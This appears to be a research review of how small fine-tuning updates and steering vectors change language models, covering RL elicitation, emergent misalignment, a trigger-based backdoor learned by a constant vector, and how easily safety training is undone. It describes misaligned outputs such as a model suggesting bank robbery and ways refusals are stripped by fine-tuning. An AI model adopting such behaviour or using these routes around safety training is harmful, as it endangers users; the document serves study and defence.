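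Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a direct search. A program proposed values for the trained numbers, counted how many of 256 problems the model solved, and used the results to choose the next values. With up to four numbers, this worked at least as well overall as reinforcement learning. But larger updates did much better. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on harder problems, its sampled score on MATH-500 rose by 6.9 points with four trained numbers, 16.9 with 256 trained numbers, and 28.5 with a rank-32 LoRA adapter that had 81 million parameters.

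### Model size and earlier exposure

Small updates work best on large models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on the 29 worked solutions mentioned earlier clearly helped only the 32-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller models got better at predicting such solutions. A rank-1 adapter, which trains 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, also substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter model, so that model did not improve just because it had more weights to train.

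A small model can still be a suitable starting point if earlier training has prepared it. *Tina* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek R1. Much of the model's reasoning may have come from that training rather than from pretraining or the adapter.

An objection to many of these results is that Qwen models had already seen a lot of similar mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main comparison because Qwen's developers report pretraining on data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The objection applies to both the 13-number result and the 32-billion-parameter result, which used Qwen.

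Other models respond much less to tiny updates. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and that Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four trained numbers.

The objection undermines the claim that training a few parameters can teach a model to reason, but it supports the view that such training elicits reasoning the model already had. If Qwen practiced similar problems in pretraining, more of the skill should already be present, and a smaller update should be enough to elicit it. The rank-1 result on Llama only reduces the problem of prior exposure, because Llama also saw mathematics in pretraining. Avoiding that problem completely requires invented tasks or controlled pretraining.

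### The pass@k dispute

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should be able to match the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

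An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is above 99%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, while its pass@100 falls to 60%.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely ones, although this check covered only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts tested.

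This is strong evidence that the training mostly elicited latent skills on these tests, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because training is unlikely to teach a model a new method for problems it can already solve. The fall in pass@k at high k also shows that the model's answers became less varied, which could hide a new skill. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers more random to compensate, the model still did worse than the base model.

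Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* that much longer reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model does not produce even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains beyond the base model's reach came on tasks where the base model had performed poorly, specifically puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' results on mathematics, where the base models were already strong. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes training a model in stages until it fully solved an invented family of puzzles designed to require new strategies.

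### Combining invented functions

The most controlled case for new skills comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 operations on strings and gave them meaningless names. One might remove repeated letters and another reverse the string, so applying both turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". The experiment had three steps:

1. Supervised training taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to perform each function from its name alone.
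2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that chained two functions, using only some of the 25.
3. The team tested the model on chains of the other functions, including chains longer than any in the reinforcement learning.

Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on both near zero. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems never got above 2.6% on chains of three. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

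Here the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. On chains of five, it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill.

A growing lead could also come from making rare steps more reliable. If a model gets each of five steps right 20% of the time, it completes the chain in 0.03% of attempts and has about a 28% chance of completing it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). If training raises the rate per step to 80%, the model completes the chain in 33% of attempts and almost always succeeds within 1,024. The trained model's lead therefore grows from 33 points at one attempt to 72 points at 1,024, even though the original model could already perform every step.

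The first round of training may also have suppressed Llama's existing ability to chain functions. That round used about 116,000 examples with one function each, and afterwards the model's most common error on chains of three was to ignore the chaining. Llama had surely seen nested functions in program code, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored that ability.

### Later results on combining skills

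Experiments in 2026 show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but results conflict on whether it can start from the separate skills alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if the earlier supervised data included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement without them, even though the model could solve the parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the model stayed below 3% after direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up on chains brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

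The experiments may disagree because their models succeeded at different rates. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model sometimes solved, while the other two experiments started with longer chains. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its rewards. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* gives a theoretical result with a similar condition. In a simplified setting, models efficiently learn to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s if long demonstrations are not exponentially rare in the earlier training data.

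The choice of training problems matters too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills was not enough for the combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

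These experiments provide little evidence about small updates. Yuan and colleagues mention no adapter in their training details, and *ProRL* presents its method as longer training rather than smaller updates. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) included a rank-256 LoRA adapter, and reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high as the adapter on unseen combinations. But the adapter's training was supervised, so the comparison does not show what an adapter can learn from rewards.

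The one-bit argument implies that a rank-1 adapter should have room for what Yuan and colleagues' model learned. One pass through their 50,000 problems, with 16 attempts each, supplies at most 800,000 bits, well below the adapter's 3 million parameters. If the adapter succeeded, it would show that a small update can produce this kind of generalization, but not that the ability to chain functions was latent.

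### Whether making a rare success reliable is teaching

If a model occasionally solves a problem by a sound method rather than a lucky guess, tuning that makes it succeed reliably is eliciting a skill it already had. Most of the gains from tiny updates seem to be of this kind. The resulting behavior can be useful but shallow, since in the extreme case the improved model differs from the original by only 26 bytes.

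Combining skills is harder to classify. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a task can be learnable with further training even if the base model never produces a complete solution, because the model may already have the separate parts. Li and Liu's definition counts a solution as a new capability if the model could not produce it within its sampling budget. The same solution may still count as elicitation under the definition based on added information, because a rule such as "apply the inner function first and pass on the result" is short and works for any pair of functions.

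Yuan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do in practice, but not that the training had to add much structure to the model. To find out how much it had to add, researchers would have to measure the smallest update that produces the same generalization and compare it with the update needed by a model whose pretraining contained no nested functions.

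## Adapters that act as a fixed push on activations

Some low-rank adapters mostly just add the same vector to a layer's output, whatever the input. Such a vector contains no procedure, so the behavior it produces must come mostly from the frozen weights. The best examples involve narrow training data, though, and adapters trained to reason or to store data seem to do more.

### When an adapter reduces to a steering vector

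A steering vector is a fixed vector v that engineers add to a model's activations (the vectors passing between its layers) as the model runs:

h′ = h + mv

Here h is the activation at one position in the text, and m sets the strength of the push. Engineers can compute v by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, or train it like any other parameter. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding v is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, so BitFit, which trains only biases, in effect trains steering vectors.

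In a rank-1 adapter, the matrices B and A are single vectors, b and a, and the adapted layer computes

W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

The correction always lies along b, and the input affects only its strength and sign, through the single number a·x. Suppose αb is (3, 4) and a·x is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three tokens. The corrections are then (5.7, 7.6), (6, 8) and (6.3, 8.4), and adding the constant vector (6, 8) each time would have almost the same effect. If a·x were 0, 0 and 6 instead, the average correction would still be (6, 8), but the adapter would change only the third token, and no constant vector could replace it.

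A higher-rank adapter adds several such terms, so it reduces to a steering vector only if the total correction is nearly the same for every input. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive a constant vector from any adapter by measuring how each activation starts to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, then averaging over many inputs. They prove that the vector approximates the adapter with little error if the activation changes almost in proportion to the adapter's strength and the change varies little between inputs.

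### Drawing conclusions from scattered examples

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for constant vectors inside trained adapters. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks involving out-of-context reasoning, where a fine-tuned model draws a conclusion that its training examples imply but never state.

| Task | Training examples | What the test asks for |
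|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behavior | Choices that always favor the risky option, or always the safe one, without labels | Whether the model is risky or safe |
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | The city's real name and facts about it |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | A description of the function in words or code |
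| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a trigger |

A rank-64 adapter on one feed-forward matrix in a single layer did at least as well on the first three tests as adapters on every layer. The team then recorded the vector this adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter used roughly one of its 64 available directions.

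Averaging the recorded vectors gave a constant vector that reproduced some of the out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the adapter. Vectors trained directly matched or beat the adapters on the first three tasks. For locations and functions, however, the experimenters decided when to apply the constant vector, adding it only at the tokens of the codename.

These vectors mostly elicit existing knowledge, but they also teach a little. Gemma could not have learned in pretraining which city "City 12345" stood for, so the vector had to supply that. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information. Everything else the model could then output about the city came from pretraining.

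Training runs with different random starts produced quite different vectors for the same function. These vectors did not resemble the difference between the model's activations for the codename and for the function's real name. Evidently, many different vectors can have the same effect, so the task determines only a small part of what a vector contains, and a learned vector need not match the model's usual representation of a concept. The vector for safe behavior was easier to interpret, because the tokens closest to it included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

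### Conditional behavior from a constant vector

A constant vector learned the backdoor task, even though the task seems to require an adapter that detects the trigger. With the same vector added at the last token of every prompt, the model chose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. The vector failed the out-of-context test, in which the model had to report that it had a trigger, but so did the LoRA adapter.

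Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's query to match the trigger's key. The last token then attends to the trigger, and picks up a value that favors risk, only if the trigger is in the prompt. When they restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The evidence is preliminary, but this mechanism would explain how an unconditional push can lead to conditional behavior, since the output of the frozen attention layers depends on whether the trigger is present.

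### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on bad examples of one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated settings, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

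*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

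To find the cause, they fitted a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate directions, to GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behavior. The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad answers in one narrow area strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

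A single direction does not account for every behavior. Pushing activations along the toxic persona direction produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while a direction related to sarcasm did produce factual errors.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that causes emergent misalignment. According to the summary by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, they produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent, though the rate for the rank-1 adapter may differ. In a companion study, the same group computed a steering vector from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and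 removing that direction from several differently trained models made them more aligned.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector can cause emergent misalignment without changing the weights. Moderate strengths caused the most misalignment, because stronger pushes made the text incoherent. In Qwen3.5-27B, pushes at layers 24 and 25 caused almost no misalignment, which suggests that later layers have to process the push for it to have a broad effect.

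Larger adapters may work in a more complicated way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three sets of harmful advice. For each model, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of those five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

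| Training data | 168 prompts | Nine prompts | Nine prompts, top five heads replaced | Nine prompts, random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A constant push in an earlier layer would also change what these heads produce, so the result is compatible with a push. But the effect does not depend on these heads alone, since more than half of the misalignment in the medical model remained after the replacement.

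### Reasoning directions already in the base model

To find the backtracking direction described earlier, Ward and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning-tuned version on the same reasoning text and averaged each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical. The direction did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it appears to represent something more abstract.

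The same push along this direction did not make the base model backtrack, so reasoning training did more than add that push. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals. They studied only one reasoning model.

Constant vectors can still account for a good part of the improvement in mathematics. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. This part of the improvement was elicited, since the word "To" contains no mathematics.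 In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector favored "Step" and helped much less.

A rank-1 adapter trained on worked solutions behaves differently. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) adapted every matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. Across three tests, the adapter recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

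Each adapted matrix has its own value of a·x, so there are 448 values per token, and they varied with the text. For example, one adapter responded to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The timing of each push seems to matter, because when the team applied the learned directions as constant vectors, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and the results were inconclusive.

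*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that reasoning training mostly teaches timing. It tests this with a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model's activity determines when to add each steering vector. Even if the hybrid matched the reasoning model, the timing would still come from the reasoning model, so training could have taught it.

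### Whether a push can only select

A constant vector leaves every weight unchanged, but strictly speaking it can do more than select among responses the network can already compute. Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, which happens if either input is 1. A constant push of −1 changes the condition to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, so the neuron fires only if both inputs are 1 and computes "and" instead of "or". With enough neurons and a separately chosen push for each, training might build functions that were not latent in any useful sense, much as a long soft prompt can in a network with random weights.

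The better argument for elicitation is that a single vector at one layer specifies very little of the behavior it produces. Incorrect advice about cars does not explain how to plan a crime, so a model trained on it must have learned that elsewhere.

The argument does not extend to adapters in general. The rank-16 adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on random strings stored about 670,000 bits, far more than one constant vector per layer of that small model could hold. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning by changing only activations, but they computed the added vector from the input, so their method is a small adapter rather than a constant push.

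Constant pushes may also be less common in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the change that tuning made to activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to the models' activations made them write text resembling their training data. But broad chat training left little or no such trace, and mixing ordinary text into the narrow data removed most of the trace. They suspect the push is a form of overfitting, since a model can reduce its loss by always favoring a topic that every training example shares.

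### Broad effects from a shallow change

A change to one layer can produce emergent misalignment, which affects answers about health, money and politics. The range of behavior that changes after fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the network has changed. A shallow change may also be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

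How easily a model recovers from misalignment can depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Both a rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters on all matrices produced misalignment. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths of the answers, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

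## What the fragility of safety training shows

Safety training makes a model decline harmful requests, but small further updates can weaken this behavior, even when they are well-meant. This fragility is good evidence that safety training leaves most of a model's harmful knowledge in place. Many people also take it as a sign that safety training barely changes a model, but it is weaker evidence about how much the training added, because small updates can also disrupt skills that nobody would call shallow.

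### From fragile to shallow

The reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. A small update removes the behavior.
2. Whatever a small update can remove was shallow.
3. So safety training added little to the model.

This argument relies on the size of an update as a guide to the size of its effect, as does the argument that a skill must have been latent if a tiny update produced it.

The second step fails for ordinary skills. Switching off the few keystone neurons described earlier wiped out a Llama model's ability to do mathematics and programming. The model had learned both from an enormous amount of text, so its dependence on a few neurons does not show that it had learned them superficially.

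Fine-tuning can do similar harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained low-rank adapters on harmless tasks for four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the tasks, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false questions about a passage, called for very short answers. Some of the adapted models then answered open-ended questions with a single letter or word. A small adapter was enough to suppress coherent writing, one of a chat model's most practiced skills. The skill was still in the frozen weights, and removing the adapter would restore it.

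### Declining as a choice

Translating French takes vocabulary and grammar. Declining a request takes much less, because a base model can already write both a refusal and a helpful answer, and training only has to change which one it picks. If those are the only two options, the probability of a refusal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the difference between the scores the model gives them. Raising p from 1% to 99% means moving s from −4.6 to 4.6, and the same shift in reverse undoes it. The size of the shift does not depend on how much the model knows about the subject of the request. Losing the refusal therefore reveals little about how the model holds its skills.

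A useful refusal also depends on recognizing which requests are harmful, which is a harder task. But a model can keep that ability and still fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a harmful response, then examines models' internal activity at those tokens. The further the response had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful text from harmless text, so the models were representing the text as harmful even as they continued it.

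### The first few tokens

The best-known evidence that safety training is shallow comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that the safety-trained version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

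| Model | Base model | Base model, reply begins "I apologize, but I cannot" | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing only the first few words of a response.

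To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and safety-trained models at each position in a set of harmful responses. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful response explains how this can be enough:

P(response) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0008, even though the second factor has not changed.

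Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write sample refusals put the refusal at the start and are unlikely to write half a harmful answer before declining. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on how to continue after one.

"Shallow" here refers to position in the response. A change that affects only the first few tokens could still involve every layer of the network, so this result does not measure how deep in the weights the change goes or how much information it contains.

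Fine-tuning is not inherently limited to the start of a response, either. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama model further on ordinary requests mixed with 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The difference from the base model then extended much further into the response. The model became harder to manipulate in several ways, though deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo its training. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, a measure of general quality, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from presenting the training examples in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens.

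Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned safety-trained models on new tasks with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens of a response close to the original ones and left later tokens much freer. The models still learned the tasks. On GSM8K, Gemma scored 63.6% with the penalty and 63.3% without it, while Llama scored 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. The models also kept most of their refusals, which is strong evidence that the fragile part of the safety training was in the opening tokens.

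### Thin wrappers over intact abilities

If safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, the abilities behind a harmful reply should survive it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied whether abilities survive fine-tuning, using small models whose abilities they controlled. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes an underlying ability and usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation of what the ability produces.

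In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string. Fine-tuning then trained it to count "b" instead, using strings that always had one more "b" than "a". The model could get these right by counting the "a"s and adding one. When pretraining had included very little practice at counting "b", the fine-tuned model apparently used this shortcut. It failed on strings without the pattern, and its internal activity still contained the count of "a". Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made it output that count again.

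A second experiment used models trained on very short stories, some of which contained a plot twist. Jain and colleagues trained the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model that had never seen a twist to write them. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the two suppressed models that started at the same level as the comparison model.

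| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then suppressed (first version) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists learned, then suppressed (second version) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists never seen | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models wrote equally few twists at the start, so those early stories could not show which of them had the ability. The speed of relearning could show this, although the figures are noisy (one of the other suppressed models went from 88% to 50% and then to 75%).

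As an exception to the wrapper finding, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes also changed the model's internal computation, which made the original count harder to read from its activity. Fine-tuning usually leaves old abilities intact because engineers tend to use low learning rates. The models were also tiny and their tasks artificial, so the experiments make it plausible, but do not demonstrate, that harmful abilities survive safety training in large models.

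### Drift back toward pretraining

Fine-tuned models also seem to fall back easily toward their pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and explain it by the amount of data in each stage of training. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and derive an analogy with springs joined end to end:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

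Here F is the force of a disturbance such as further fine-tuning, |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, so the model's fit to the smallest dataset worsens the most. If pretraining used a million times as much data as safety training, the fit to the safety data should worsen about a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

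To test this, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on text generated by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions' text was easier to predict.

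In another test, models trained on more positive movie reviews lost their positivity faster when they were then trained on negative ones. The drop later slowed, as the theory predicts for a model approaching its pretrained state. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and that they have not tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

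This drift happens in both directions. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models with emergent misalignment returned to normal just as readily when trained on harmless data. Recent fine-tuning seems fragile whether it made the model better or worse.

Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation of what makes it more or less fragile. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model at one position in the text is

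rebound = −q × N₊ + (1 − q) × N₋

where q is the probability that the response will turn out safe. N₊ measures how narrow the choice of next token is among safe responses, and N₋ does the same for unsafe ones. Each is the sum of the squared token probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. Take a model that is safe 90% of the time, with N₋ at 0.1. If all its refusals use the same token, the rebound is −0.89, a strong pull away from safety. If they are spread over ten tokens, it is only −0.08.

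The experiments fit this prediction. Models trained on fixed-template refusals lost their safety faster during later training than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. Part of the fragility therefore comes from repetitive training data, which developers can change.

### What remains after the behavior is gone

If safety training added little, which is the third step of the argument, a model that has lost its refusals should be much like one that never had them. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models toward a behavior, training them away from it until they scored about the same as before, and then training them toward it again. The longer the first round, the faster the models relearned the behavior in the third. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of movie reviews.

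The first round had therefore left something in the weights that was not visible in the models' scores. The effect is also worrying, because a model that was once misaligned and then repaired can become misaligned again unusually fast. Huang and colleagues advise against judging alignment by behavior alone. Their results cover only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they could not measure the forces in their theory directly, so the experiments test its general predictions but not its exact form.

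### Knowledge the model never learned

Fragile refusals would matter less if the model had no harmful knowledge to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one test of the filtered subject.

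The team compared the filtered models with models that had seen the documents and then undergone the circuit-breaking described earlier. Before any further training, the two approaches worked about equally well. Restoring the knowledge took much more training in the filtered models, which remained resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

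The most informative comparison used encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject. After training on it, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models showed no change. Unrelated text cannot teach the missing facts, so any that came back must already have been in the weights. Circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, much as password-locking suppresses a skill, whereas the filtered models did not have it.

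The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer the questions on their own, but they could still answer them when a passage in the prompt contained the facts.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering works better as models grow. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

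The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than unfiltered ones. A model evidently does not need to know a subject to decline questions about it. Ordinary safety training, by contrast, teaches a model to decline questions it could answer.

The time it takes to restore knowledge is an imperfect measure of whether it was absent. O'Brien and colleagues' filters deliberately removed too much, so the models may have had to relearn some harmless biology as well. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the speed of recovery also depends on how a model's weights represent its behavior, and that this alone can erase the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. *DETER* (2026) explores training that would make a subject harder to learn later. After such training,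 slow learning would reflect added resistance as well as missing knowledge. The result with unrelated text is less affected by these problems because it depends on whether the knowledge returns without being taught, rather than how fast.

Filtering also does not make refusals more robust. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from pretraining has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, and refusal is one of these tendencies.

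### Telling lost safety from lost ability

The first step of the argument, that a small update removes the behavior, also needs checking in each case. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues' adapted models answered safety questions with a single letter, Meta's automated judge, Llama Guard, rated many of the answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't provide harmful help. These ratings reflected the models' lost ability to reply coherently rather than a loss of safety.

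Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the replies' perplexity with a separate language model. If the replies are fluent and harmful, the model has become less safe. If they are incoherent, the safety score means little, and testers could instead put the safety questions in the format the model was trained on. Asking the model some harmless open-ended questions would also help, since a model that answers those with a single letter too has a general problem.

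The choice of test matters even when the replies are coherent. A model can respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining the risks, so counting refusals and counting harmful replies can give different results. After training on GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Safety generally got worse early in training and then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they had started.
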